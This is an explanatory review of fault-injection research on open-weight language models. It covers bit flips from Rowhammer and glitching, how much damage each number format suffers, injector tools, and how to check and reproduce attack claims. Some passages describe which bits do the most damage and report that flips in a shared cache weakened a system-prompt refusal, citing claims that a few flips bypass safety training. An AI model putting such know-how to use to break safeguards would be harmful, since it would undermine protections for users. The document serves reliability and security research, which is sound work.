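# Open-weight fault-injection testbeds and public datasets for checking claims about hardware attacks on AI models

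## Hardware faults in AI models and what it takes to check a claim about them

Hardware faults in AI models are physical errors in the machines that run them. For example, a memory cell may lose its charge or a circuit may return a wrong result, and the model then computes with the wrong value. Most research concerns bit flips, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or a 1 becomes a 0. Bit flips can be accidental or deliberate. Researchers claim that an attacker who flips a few well-chosen bits can destroy a model's accuracy or remove its refusals. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that bypassed a language model's safety training with as few as 5 to 25 bit flips.

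Checking a claim about a hardware fault in an AI model requires a copy of the same model, a way to cause the same fault, and a record of what happened the first time. The model is usually open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose, in software or hardware, to observe its effect. A testbed combines models, a fault injector, workloads and scoring in a shared set-up so that others can run the same fault experiment.

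### Where a model sits in memory

A running language model works with weights, activations and a key-value cache, and a fault does different damage in each.

A model's weights are the parameters set during training. At start-up, software copies them from disk into the main memory of the graphics processor (GPU), a form of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). From there they pass through small, fast caches to the circuits that do the arithmetic. A model with eight billion weights at 16 bits each fills 16 gigabytes, or 128 billion bits. Activations are the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next, and most exist for a fraction of a second.

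The key-value cache (KV cache) lasts longer than an activation but not as long as a weight. For every token (a word or piece of a word) the model has processed, each attention layer stores two vectors, a key and a value, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for the next token. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) describes how vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens in one contiguous stretch of GPU memory. Each block takes up about 2.25 mebibytes for the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. When many requests start with the same system prompt, vLLM keeps one physical copy of that prompt's blocks, and all of those requests read it.

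The harm a fault does depends a good deal on how long the wrong number stays in use. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits in three open-weight models while the models were reading their prompts. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, average accuracy was 42.4 per cent without faults, 40.2 with a flip in an activation and 38.2 with a flip in a weight. They argue that a bad activation passes through one computation and does no further harm if the next token is still correct, whereas a bad weight distorts every later step. Flips in the KV cache lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point on a set of science questions, but that result covers a cache serving one request. When Yamamoto and Matsuura sent 100 requests in sequence through the same flipped bit in a shared cache block, they found no sign of the effect fading.

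A fault model states which faults an experiment assumes, where they occur, how many there are and how long they last. "We flipped a bit" is an incomplete description because it doesn't say where the bit was or how long the fault lasted.

### How faults arise

A DRAM cell stores its bit as charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks by itself, so the memory controller has to refresh every cell at fixed intervals, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds (Kim, Patel and colleagues, 2020, *Revisiting RowHammer*). If a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit flips.

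High-energy particles, heat and electromagnetic interference can all flip bits. Huang and colleagues add the slow decay of the silicon as a cause. Tahmasivand and colleagues make no distinction between accidental and malicious flips, which is sensible for a system that detects faults, since a corrupted weight gives the same wrong answer in either case. The distinction is essential for judging an attack, because stray particles strike at random, while almost all attacks in the literature depend on hitting a particular bit.

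Rowhammer is the main way to flip bits in memory deliberately. Repeatedly activating one row of memory cells disturbs the cells in neighbouring rows, and the attacker needs only to run code on the machine. Kim and colleagues tested 1,580 chips from the three major manufacturers and found that newer chips flip more easily. Among DDR3 chips, the first flip came after 69,200 activations of each adjacent row in the older group and 22,400 in the newer one. The weakest LPDDR4 chip needed only 4,800. The researchers had switched off every protection they could, so a machine in service may be far more resistant. Other teams have since produced Rowhammer flips on graphics cards.

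Glitching disturbs a running chip from outside. *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?* (Breier and Hou, 2022) compares the methods. A voltage glitch briefly disturbs the power supply. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil induces stray currents in the circuit. A laser can precisely target a very small area, but the attacker must normally first remove the chip's packaging without breaking the chip. Breier and Hou estimate that a typical electromagnetic set-up costs about $30,000 and a laser set-up about $100,000, although they also found voltage attacks that used a $30 board. Most of these methods require physical access to the device, and the exceptions exploit power-management controls that software can reach.

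Glitches often do something other than flip a stored bit. They can make a processor skip an instruction or change a whole byte to a random value. Yet Breier and Hou observe that most fault attacks on neural networks assume the attacker can flip a bit at a chosen position, which is a strong assumption. A single bit flip is also a doubtful model of faults in computing circuits, as opposed to memory. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a gate-level simulation of a production-class GPU that ran for more than three million simulator hours. Some faults produced zeros, infinities or invalid numbers, and those that flipped bits usually flipped more than one. An experiment that flips one bit of a stored weight therefore imitates a disturbed memory cell fairly well but a defective multiplier poorly.

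### One number in three formats

What a flip does to a value depends on the number format and on the position of the bit. Take a weight of 0.5.

BF16, a common format for language models, has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. The exponent sets the scale of the number and the mantissa its fine detail. With sign *s*, exponent *E* and mantissa *M* read as whole numbers, an ordinary value is

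(−1)^*s* × 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + *M*/128).

For 0.5, the exponent is 126 and the mantissa is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to *E*, and the value becomes 2^127. FP16 also has 16 bits but gives only five of them to the exponent, with an offset of 15 instead of 127, so the same kind of flip multiplies the value by 2^16. INT8 stores a whole number from −128 to 127, which the software multiplies by a scale factor, the step size. Flipping the top bit changes the value by 128 steps. The table assumes a step of 0.01.

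| Format and bit flipped | Bits before | Bits after | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, top exponent bit | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0 11111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| BF16, lowest mantissa bit | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0 01111110 0000001 | about 0.504 |
| FP16, top exponent bit | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |
| INT8, top bit | 00110010 | 10110010 | −0.78 |

Experimental results match this arithmetic fairly closely. Huang and colleagues flipped activation bits in an FP16 model from Microsoft's Phi family and measured its accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 62.8 per cent when they flipped the top exponent bit and above 80 per cent when they flipped a bit in any other position. They rank quantized integers as the format that recovers best from flips, followed by FP16 and the 32-bit format, with BF16 last because its large exponent field lets a single flip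 change a value so much.

Even small changes to a value can affect a model's output. Yamamoto and Matsuura tested all 16 bit positions of BF16 values in the shared cache of Qwen3-8B, with 150 trials for each. Changing the top exponent bit reduced the output to gibberish in 127 trials. Changing the lowest mantissa bit, which alters a value by less than one per cent, never produced gibberish, but it did change the text of about 20 per cent of the responses.

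The table also shows that in both floating-point formats, the catastrophic flip goes from 0 to 1 for any value between −2 and 2, because the top exponent bit of such a value is 0. An attacker using Rowhammer cannot choose the direction in which a given cell flips, so a cell that only flips from 1 to 0 cannot be used for this attack, even if it flips easily.

### Telling whether a fault did anything

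To see the effect of a fault, an experimenter compares the faulty run with a fault-free one, called the golden run. This comparison is meaningful only if two fault-free runs produce the same output. Huang and colleagues therefore make the model pick the most probable token at every step instead of sampling at random. Yamamoto and Matsuura also ran 60 trials without injecting a fault, and every output matched its baseline token for token.

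A fault is masked if the output is the same with it as without it. Masking is common; 325 of the 2,400 flips in Yamamoto and Matsuura's scan changed none of the responses. A fault that is masked for the tested prompts may still change the output for others. Other faults are easy to notice because the program crashes or the memory reports an error. Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits so that the memory can detect errors. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit in a group and detects two, but can miss three.

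Silent data corruption (SDC) is troublesome because it produces a wrong result without any error signal. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) use the term for hardware faults that bypass the system's detection. They found that such corruption can look like harmless numerical noise or send a training run off course.

A fault can change a language model's answer without making it wrong, because a different answer may be just as good. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026), a follow-up study, flipped the top mantissa bit of cached values and examined responses that had been correct beforehand. Of those that changed, 2.3 per cent became incorrect on a set of programming problems and 59 per cent on a set of trivia questions. (The trivia figure is probably too high, because the scorer rejected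 some right answers that were merely reworded. Yamamoto and Matsuura's own reading gives 47 per cent.) A paper that reports how many outputs a flip "corrupted" could mean those that changed or those that became incorrect, and on the programming problems the first count is more than forty times the second.

### The two parts of an attack claim

A claim such as "an attacker can ruin this model by flipping ten bits" combines a claim about hardware with a claim about the model. The hardware claim is that someone can flip these bits in the required direction on a real machine, without causing so many collateral flips (flips alongside the intended ones) that the attack fails. The model claim is that the fault, once present, has the stated effect. Evidence for one claim provides little support for the other, and papers do not always distinguish them.

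Open weights let anyone test the statement about the model. They can download the same parameters, change the stated bits in software, and compare the result with a fault-free "golden" run, using only the hardware needed to run the model. With a closed model, only the company that holds the weights can do this. Software injection cannot support the statement about hardware, because an injector can change any bit in either direction, whether or not a real fault could. Evidence for that statement comes from test benches, which produce real faults under controlled conditions, and from flip profiles, which record the cells that flipped in one particular memory device.

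Yamamoto and Matsuura's work on the shared cache is a good example because they separate the parts of their claim themselves. They assume "ideal bit targeting", meaning that the attacker can flip a bit at any chosen position in a cached value, and they claim no end-to-end attack. Their follow-up lists what a physical attack would need. First, the attacker must find out whether the target prompt is in the cache, which other researchers have shown how to do. Second, the attacker must flip the chosen bit. Rowhammer experiments have flipped the top exponent bit and the top mantissa bit of 16-bit values, but not the sign bit. Third, the flip must land in a long-lived shared block, which nobody has demonstrated.

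When Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the problem to the maintainers of vLLM, the maintainers declined to act because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. Their objection concerns the hardware half of the claim, so it could hold even if all the measurements of harm are right. Severity scores also depend on the hardware half. Yamamoto and Matsuura first rated the vulnerability at 1.8 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10, assuming that an attacker needs physical access. If running code on the same GPU is enough, the score is 2.5 for bit flips that leave the output coherent and 5.3 when flips that turn the output to gibberish are also included.

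### Three senses of repeating an experiment

"Others have confirmed it" can also mean several things. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes much of computer science, defines three terms in ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*:

- Repeatability: the same team can reliably get its own result again, with the same set-up.
- Reproducibility: an independent team gets the same result using the authors' own artifacts, that is, the code, data and instructions released with the paper.
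- Replicability: an independent team gets the same result with artifacts that it developed completely by itself.

ACM swapped the last two terms for badges issued after 15 May 2020, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). A "replicated" badge on an earlier paper may therefore mean only that someone else got the result with the authors' code. Version 1.0 of ACM's rules, *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), requires results to agree within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, and the differences must not change the paper's main claims.

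All three are feasible when the claim is about a fault's effect on an open-weight model. Huang and colleagues published their injector's code, so another team can rerun their experiments on the same models. Replication takes more work but gives stronger evidence. If the original injector flips the wrong bit, rerunning it will reproduce the paper's results, but a second injector written from scratch probably will not.

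The hardware half is harder to repeat in any of these senses because it depends on a particular memory device, which can't be downloaded like code or data. A second graphics card of the same model has its own weak cells, so another team may well show that cards of that type flip bits, but it cannot expect to see the same bits flip. Researchers also withhold some tools for good reason. Yamamoto and Matsuura promise to release their code and data except for anything that would help with physical Rowhammer attacks. Little is lost in their case, since they made no physical attack. When a paper does report one, the same policy lets outsiders rerun the effect on the model, but for the rest they have only the paper's account and any flip records published with it.

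## Software that injects faults into open-weight language models

A fault injector for a language model is a program that changes a number while the model is running. It needs no access to the memory chips, because the software that runs the model can read and overwrite the weights, the activations and the cache. Most injectors extend two open-source libraries, PyTorch and Hugging Face's Transformers. PyTorch does the arithmetic, and Transformers downloads open-weight models and runs them through PyTorch.

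### One injection from start to finish

The procedure varies little between tools:

1. Load a fixed version of the model and of the software around it. Huang and colleagues identify each model by its Hugging Face name (Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, for example) and give the versions of PyTorch and Transformers.
2. Run the workload without a fault and save the outputs as the golden run.
3. Choose where the fault goes. Models keep their numbers in arrays called tensors, so the experimenter has to name a tensor, an element of that tensor and a bit within the element.
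4. Choose when it happens: before the model reads the prompt, say, or as it generates the tenth token.
5. Flip the bit, run the same workload again and compare the outputs with the golden run.
6. Put the original value back before the next trial.

Yamamoto and Matsuura flip a bit with the standard operation *v′* = *v* ⊕ 2^*p*. Here *v* is the stored number read as an integer, *p* is the position of the bit, counting from 0 at the right, and ⊕ ("exclusive or") inverts the bits of *v* wherever 2^*p* has a 1, which is only at position *p*. Flipping bit 14 of 0.5 in BF16 gives the 1.7 × 10^38 from the earlier table. PyTorch does not support this operation on floating-point numbers, so the injector treats the same bits as an integer for the flip and then switches back.

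Flipping the same bit again restores the original weight exactly. If the experimenter forgets to do this between trials, faults accumulate and later results reflect more than one fault. Restoring the weight may not be enough, because the KV cache can still hold entries that the model computed with the faulty weight.

### Faults that stay and faults that pass

LLMFI, Huang and colleagues' fault injector, corrupts models using PyTorch hooks. A hook is a function that a programmer can attach to any part of a model to run just before or just after that part does its computation. LLMFI corrupts weights with a hook that runs before the computation and activations with a hook that runs after it. Huang and colleagues call a corrupted weight a memory fault and a corrupted activation a computation fault.

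Unlike a corrupted weight, a corrupted activation lasts for only one pass through the model, but it can still affect later passes. If the fault occurs while the model is processing the prompt, it may put wrong values in the KV cache, which the model uses to compute every later token. If the fault changes a generated token, the model takes the changed token as input for the tokens that follow.

### Three injectors

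The first of these tools were TensorFI (2018), for models written in Google's TensorFlow library, and PyTorchFI (2020), for PyTorch. Howard (2025) writes in *GoldenTransformer* that they mainly serve the convolutional networks common in image recognition and offer limited support for transformers, the architecture of nearly all language models. The Harvard Architecture, Circuits and Compilers research group used PyTorchFI to build *Goldeneye*, a simulator of number formats that can inject faults, and Howard took the idea for GoldenTransformer from Goldeneye.

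GoldenTransformer offers the widest choice of faults. It can flip bits in weights, add noise to activations or set them to zero, switch off attention heads, and corrupt the mask that determines which tokens the model can attend to. The user lists the faults in a short Python script, typically with a layer number and a "severity", whose meaning depends on the fault. For bit flips, severity is the probability of flipping a bit in the mantissa of a weight, so this setting never changes the exponent, where flips do serious damage. The tool restores the original parameters from a copy. It finds a model's layers by looking for a list with a particular name, so models that use a different name may need extra code.

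Howard tested fault injection on two small models and calls the experiments proofs of concept. Random noise in the weights of DistilBERT, a compact text classifier, lowered its accuracy on 50 film reviews whichever layer received the noise. Howard reports results for ten layers, but the standard DistilBERT has six transformer blocks, so anyone repeating the experiment would first need to find out what Howard counted as a layer. In GPT-2, with 117 million weights, Howard flipped single mantissa bits in ten layers, one layer at a time, with 30 random seeds each, and measured how well the model predicted 100 short passages from Wikipedia. Only one layer showed a significant effect. With ten layers and 95 per cent confidence intervals, there is roughly a 40 per cent chance that at least one layer would appear significant even if the flips had no effect, so the safest reading is that mantissa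 flips did very little.

LLMFI reads the type, location and timing of a fault from a configuration file. The location can be a single weight matrix, a whole attention layer, one of the model's transformer blocks, or a random choice. LLMFI finds it by matching names against patterns, because developers divide up the same architecture differently. Phi, for instance, computes queries, keys and values with one merged matrix, while DeepSeek and Gemma models use separate ones. LLMFI's main advantage is that users can time a fault to an individual generated token. Huang and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 10 to 15 per cent. A science question that took Phi 780 to 840 milliseconds without the injector took 870 to 920 with it. The whole study used about 3,000 hours of GPU time, mostly on Nvidia A100 cards.

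LLMEI, from Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, is built for many flips at once. The user gives a number of flips or a bit error rate, which is the probability that any given bit flips, for each part of the model in a JSON file (a common text format for settings). LLMEI then draws an "error map" with one entry for every bit of the chosen weights or activations, and applies the whole map in one operation. Wen and colleagues say that this makes injection more than a thousand times faster than converting each number with the general-purpose Python libraries that other tools use. Their experiments still took 3,200 GPU hours, since running the models costs far more than flipping the bits. (Two of LLMEI's developers also mentored Howard, so LLMEI and GoldenTransformer are not entirely independent.)

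### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Huang and colleagues used LLMFI to test three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights (Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-chat and Gemma-7B) on 13 public tasks. In each trial, they flipped one bit at a random location. They divide inference into three stages. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the whole prompt and fills the KV cache. In the second, it processes the last prompt token to produce the first token of the answer. In the third, it generates the rest of the answer one token at a time.

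They injected ten faults per question for every model, task, type of fault and stage, but give no overall total. The table below shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each HumanEval figure for runs with faults is based on 4,920 runs. ARC consists of school science questions, BoolQ of yes-or-no questions, and GSM8K of school mathematics problems.

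| Task and flipped value | No fault | Prefill | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, activation | 76.3 | 75.7 | 73.4 | 76.2 |
| ARC, weight | 76.3 | 74.9 | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| BoolQ, activation | 83.7 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 83.7 |
| BoolQ, weight | 83.7 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| GSM8K, activation | 61.2 | 60.4 | 60.0 | 60.5 |
| GSM8K, weight | 61.2 | 59.3 | 59.0 | 60.2 |
| HumanEval, activation | 42.4 | 40.2 | 38.5 | 42.0 |
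| HumanEval, weight | 42.4 | 38.2 | 37.4 | 41.9 |

On ARC and BoolQ, bit flips during the later tokens had almost no effect. This reflects the scoring more than the models, since the first token of the answer determines whether it counts as correct. For the same reason, activation flips do the most harm at the first token, where the model has no chance to recover before it answers. Weight flips did more harm during prefill, when they could distort the model's record of the whole prompt, than at the first token, when the model was processing only one token.

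The programming and mathematics tasks need long answers, and on these both types of fault did the most damage at the first token, though often by less than a point. Faults at later tokens seemed mild partly because of the test design. Each struck one randomly chosen step, and HumanEval answers could run to 512 tokens, so some flips came too late to matter in a short answer. Huang and colleagues therefore ran Phi again with faults at fixed steps from the 2nd to the 64th, and found that it recovered less often from the early ones. They also took one GSM8K problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth step. Accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent at most steps but fell by up to 10 points at two. They suspect that the reasoning depends on those tokens, as it would on a number in a calculation. They describe LLMFI as the first injector to model the stages of inference in detail, although *ReaLM*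 (2025) had already compared prefill with generation in LLaMA-2-7B.

In most of Huang and colleagues' tests, where a fault occurred mattered less than when it occurred. When they flipped activations in one block of Phi at a time, accuracy on ARC was 81.3 to 82.2 per cent for the first 29 blocks and about 80.3 per cent for the last three. Within the last block, the most sensitive part was the matrix down_proj, which turns a long list of numbers into a shorter one. The most robust was gate_up_proj, which turns a short list into a longer one. They conclude that errors are diluted when the data is expanded and concentrated when it is compressed. Another possible explanation is that down_proj comes last in the block, so an error in its output has the least computation ahead of it. A test in one block can't separate the two explanations.

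Phi-3.5-MoE, a larger relative of Phi, was more robust to flipped weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses only some of its weights. On ARC, flips during prefill lowered its score by 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 for the ordinary Phi. Only 20 to 30 per cent of the experts were active on these tasks, so many of the flips hit weights the model never used.

In the same study's test of individual bit positions, described earlier, Phi's accuracy on BoolQ reached 92.9 per cent for some positions, although it scores 84.0 per cent without any fault. A random bit flip is very unlikely to make a model nine points better, so perhaps these runs used a smaller or different set of questions. The collapse at the top exponent bit is large enough to be credible despite this problem, but the differences between the other positions may be noise.

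### From one flip to millions

Wen and colleagues studied the effect of increasing the number of bit flips. They tested three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They also tested code models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families and general LLaMA models, again with up to 8 billion weights, on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They flipped bits in the weights at error rates from 10^-12 to 10^-4 and ran ten trials per setting. They did not compare prefill with generation.

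The damaged answers fell into four types: nonsense tokens, drift into another language, faulty reasoning in fluent text, and answers that stopped too early. On the mathematics problems, faulty reasoning was most common at low error rates, language drift and early stops appeared at middle rates, and nonsense was most common at high rates. The code models changed more abruptly, from mostly faulty reasoning at rates up to 10^-9 to only nonsense above that.

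At a per-bit error rate of 10^-12, an eight-billion-weight model, which has 128 billion bits, averages 0.13 flips per trial, and about 88 per cent of trials have no flips. The faulty reasoning at that rate must therefore be mostly mistakes the model makes without any flips. At 10^-9 the average is 128 flips, of which about eight hit a top exponent bit. Any one of those eight can be catastrophic in BF16, so the sudden collapse is unsurprising. At 10^-4 the average is nearly 13 million flips.

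The same arithmetic complicates their comparisons. Some larger models got worse at lower error rates than smaller ones, but at any given rate an eight-billion-weight model receives eight times as many flips as a one-billion-weight model. Wen and colleagues also found that faults in the attention and MLP layers did more harm than faults in the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. But the MLP layers hold most of the weights, so they receive most of the flips, and a flip in the embedding table changes nothing if it lands in the row of a token that never appears. LLMEI can also inject an equal number of flips into each part, which would make the comparison fairer.

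### One flip in a shared cache block

GoldenTransformer, LLMFI and LLMEI all work on a model that runs by itself. Yamamoto and Matsuura had to put their injector inside the serving program to study the cache that vLLM shares between requests. They patched the vLLM function that runs the model so that it flips one bit in a cached block. Each trial starts with a warm-up that fills the cache. The model then answers a batch of requests, the injector flips the bit, and the model answers the same requests again. The injector targets cached values rather than keys because a changed value goes directly into the result of the attention layer.

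Of the 2,400 flips in the scan of bit positions, 1,797 changed some but not all of the responses in the batch. Another 102 changed every response but left the text coherent, and 176 turned the whole batch into gibberish. All 176 were in the upper exponent bits. About 45 per cent of responses changed whether the batch had 2 requests or 32, so larger batches had more altered responses.

They then served two groups of requests with different system prompts and corrupted the cached prompt of one group. The other group's responses matched the baseline in all 120 trials, whereas a fault in the weights would affect every user of the model. They also tested whether the effects faded over time, using 24,000 requests on Qwen3-8B and a LLaMA model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. vLLM never removed a corrupted block from the cache during a run.

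Huang and colleagues found that cache faults lowered ARC scores by less than a point on average. Much of the apparent conflict with these results comes from the different measures used. Most disturbances leave a multiple-choice answer unchanged, but a reply of up to 128 tokens has many places where a word can change. Huang and colleagues' average also obscures large differences between layers. In Phi, accuracy was 82.5 per cent with faults in the cache of layer 8 and 73.3 per cent with faults in that of layer 9.

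The follow-up study by Yamamoto and Matsuura found that the effect of bit flips depends heavily on the task. Flipping the top mantissa bit at 30 places in the shared cache changed 0.5 per cent of the correct answers on trivia questions, 13 per cent on a set of programming problems, and 64 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test on which the model writes out its reasoning. The share of correct answers that became wrong was 3.8 per cent on MMLU-Pro and about 0.3 per cent on each of the other two.

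The flips mainly spoiled answers to questions that the model was already unsure of. Yamamoto and Matsuura had the model answer each question 16 times with random sampling and no fault, and marked the questions it sometimes got wrong. On the trivia task, these made up 11 per cent of the questions but accounted for all 204 answers that the flips spoiled. Two research groups could therefore inject identical faults into identical models and report very different harm only because one chose harder questions.

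Yamamoto and Matsuura also tested a system prompt that forbids medical advice. Twelve of 2,670 responses broke the rule after a flip. Each began with the required refusal and then made a medical claim, for example that redness can be a sign of an infection that needs treatment. All twelve came from two of the 89 requests, so they are evidence that a flip can weaken a refusal but too narrow a basis for estimating how often it would.

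### Faults that hardware may not produce

Yamamoto and Matsuura list the physical constraints on Rowhammer that their injector ignores. For example, manufacturers do not publish how addresses map to physical rows, which makes it hard to target a particular bit. Ignoring these constraints can make an attack look easier than it is. However, most of these experiments flip bits at random, which can understate the harm, because an attacker who can search for the most damaging bit may do far more harm than the average random flip.

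ECC raises a similar problem because, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, it may correct a single flip in a GPU's main memory. They defend the single-flip assumption on the grounds that some GPUs and on-chip memories lack full protection, and that one flip is the smallest disturbance worth studying. To better approximate faults that ECC cannot correct, they also flipped two bits in the same weight of Phi. Average accuracy over the 13 tasks fell to 61.9 per cent, compared with 64.0 for one flip and 65.5 for none. But the usual ECC would detect the two flips, so this fault wouldn't be silent on a protected GPU either.

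Wen and colleagues take their fault model from SRAM, the fast memory on the processor chip, and apply it to all of the model's weights, but most of those weights sit in DRAM at any given moment. They put the typical error rate of ECC-protected DRAM in data centres at 10^-12 to 10^-11, and the collapses in their results occur at far higher rates.

Hooks are also limited in simulating faults in computing circuits, because they can change the finished output of a matrix multiplication but not the intermediate sums. Tools such as NVBitFI and LLTFI inject faults at a lower level. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) applies NVBitFI to language models.

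### The same flip in another program

Even a fault that hardware can produce may have a different effect when another program runs the same model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared Transformers with five popular programs for running language models, including vLLM and Ollama. They injected no faults, kept the weights and hardware the same, sent one request at a time, and always took the most probable token. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models that Wen and colleagues tested, solved 78.5 per cent of the GSM8K problems in Transformers and 61.9 per cent in Ollama.

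That 16.6-point gap is several times larger than any average drop in the table above. Much of it comes from settings that an experimenter can correct. Ollama added an extra token at the start of the prompt and penalized repetition by default. Turning off the penalty alone raised the score by 11.7 points. After Pape and colleagues aligned such settings, smaller differences remained because the programs add numbers in different orders and round them differently.

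Rounding differences matter when two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, which is also when a small bit flip is most likely to change the text. A flip that has no effect on the answer in Transformers could therefore change it in vLLM, or the reverse. LLMFI also departs slightly from ordinary use by making an extra pass through the model to separate the first token from prefill. The comparison with a golden run is still fair because both runs use the same software, but the size of a measured drop depends on that software as well as the model.

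A model's answers can change even when the software stays the same and no fault is injected. Yamamoto and Matsuura ran the same model in the same version of vLLM and changed only how requests were grouped into batches. This changed 11 per cent of the answers to the programming problems, nearly as many as a flip did, although none became wrong. On MMLU-Pro, the new grouping turned 1.5 per cent of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 3.8 per cent for a flip. An experimenter who compares a faulty run with a fault-free "golden" run from a different batch would count those changes as damage from the fault.

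## Injecting faults into GPU instructions and simulated circuits

Injectors such as LLMFI change a number after the hardware has computed it. A real fault starts in a register or a logic gate, and it may disappear or spread before any tensor holds a wrong value. Researchers therefore also inject faults at lower levels, where they can target more of the hardware, but these experiments usually take longer or provide less information about what went wrong.

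| Level | What a fault can hit | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler code | Any value in the compiled model, including memory addresses | How a GPU divides and schedules the work |
| GPU instructions | The registers that instructions use | Schedulers and the circuits inside the arithmetic units |
| Simulated circuit | Any register or wire in the simulated design | Every part of the chip outside the simulation |
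| Neutron beam | Everything in the irradiated part of a real chip | Where the particle struck and how the error spread |

### Compiler code and the 3.5-fold gap

Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman (2022) built LLTFI so that one injector could handle models from different frameworks. The user exports a trained model to ONNX, a common exchange format, and a converter turns it into LLVM IR, an intermediate language that compilers translate into machine code. A single matrix multiplication becomes a long series of loads, multiplications, additions and address calculations. LLTFI can flip a bit in any of these while the model runs.

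Agarwal and his colleagues compared LLTFI with TensorFI on six machine-learning programs. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) describes TensorFI as a high-level tool; it corrupts the finished output of an operation. The group's project page at the University of British Columbia, *Resilience Assessment of ML Models under Hardware Faults*, reports that TensorFI underestimated the programs' reliability 3.5-fold on average for single bit flips, relative to LLTFI.

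The reason is that TensorFI assumes every fault gets as far as an operation's output, and many don't. A flipped low bit can disappear in rounding. A corrupted number may be multiplied by zero, or compared with another number that is still smaller. The chance that a fault makes the final answer wrong is

*P*(wrong answer) = *r* × *h*,

where *r* is the chance that the fault reaches the operation's output and *h* is the chance that a corrupted output then spoils the answer. TensorFI measures *h* and in effect sets *r* to 1. If nothing else differed between the tools, a 3.5-fold gap would mean that about 29 per cent of the flips in compiler code reach an output. But *h* differs too, because one flip in compiler code can corrupt many outputs if later operations reuse the value, and a flipped address may crash the program instead of giving a wrong answer.

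Despite its extra detail, LLTFI ran 27 per cent faster than TensorFI on average in this comparison. Its main weakness is that it imitates faults in an ordinary processor (CPU), as UBC acknowledges, whereas most large models run on GPUs or other accelerators. Members of the same group have since built DLAFI, which they present as a way to imitate permanent accelerator faults from compiler code (Sadati, Chan and colleagues, *DLAFI*, 2025).

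### Flipping bits in a running GPU

NVBitFI injects faults into programs running on a real GPU, without needing their source code. It intercepts each GPU program as it starts, adds its own code around chosen instructions and flips a bit in a register, a small store that holds numbers an instruction works on.

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* extends NVBitFI and applies it to six small models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights. In the basic experiment, the injector picks an executed instruction at random and flips one random bit in a register it reads. Some runs had up to eight such faults. The study counts any changed token as silent data corruption.

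Crashes were much more common than silent errors. The researchers tested ten of the 32 bit positions in a register, with 500 runs for each. In positions 0 to 12, about 17 per cent of flips crashed the program and fewer than 1 per cent silently changed the output. Positions 16 to 28 had somewhat more crashes and hardly more silent errors. At position 30, the top exponent bit of a 32-bit floating-point number, silent errors reached 23.4 per cent for GPT-2 and 24.2 per cent for Llama 3.2. The sign bit next to it did far less harm. (A rate below 1 per cent means fewer than five of 500 runs, so small differences among the lower positions tell us little.)

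The effect of a fault depended largely on the type of instruction it hit. Faults in integer instructions mostly caused crashes, because GPUs use these instructions to compute memory addresses. The most vulnerable integer instructions, which shift bits, combine them or compute addresses, were rare in these models. Floating-point instructions were individually less vulnerable, but so common that they accounted for 59 per cent of silent errors.

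The researchers also traced 200 silent errors to their causes. Wrong numbers caused 178 of them, and wrong addresses caused the other 22. In one case, a bit flip turned about 0.2 into a number the study gives as 3.4 × 10^38, though flipping the top exponent bit of 0.2 actually gives about 6.8 × 10^37. In another, the GPU computed the right number but stored it in the wrong place. An injector that only changes weights or activations can't directly imitate that error.

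They also checked which part of the model was most likely to pass an error on. When a fault corrupted the output of the last layer, which scores the candidate tokens, the smaller Qwen3 model's answer changed in more than 18 per cent of cases. For the normalization layers, the figure was generally below 2 per cent.

The vulnerability analysis took about 1,750 GPU hours, or roughly a minute or less per run. Summarizing one text executed trillions of instructions, and a full dataset would have needed too many runs, so the study used a single example from each of six tasks. After eight faults, some models still solved their GSM8K problem in about 60 per cent of runs, whereas GPT-2's success rate on a WikiText-2 passage fell from 68.6 per cent to below 10 per cent as faults were added. The study concludes that language modelling and long text generation are more fragile than reasoning. One example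 per task is too little to support that, especially since Yamamoto and Matsuura found that the harm depends heavily on which questions the model was already unsure of.

### Faults during training

Altenbernd and colleagues used NVBit, the library NVBitFI is built on, to study faults during training instead of inference. They wrote their own injector because they wanted intermittent faults, which come and go as they might in an ageing chip. The injector flips a bit in a register just before a matrix-multiply instruction reads it, then restores the register. They trained Llama-style models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights from scratch on one GPU.

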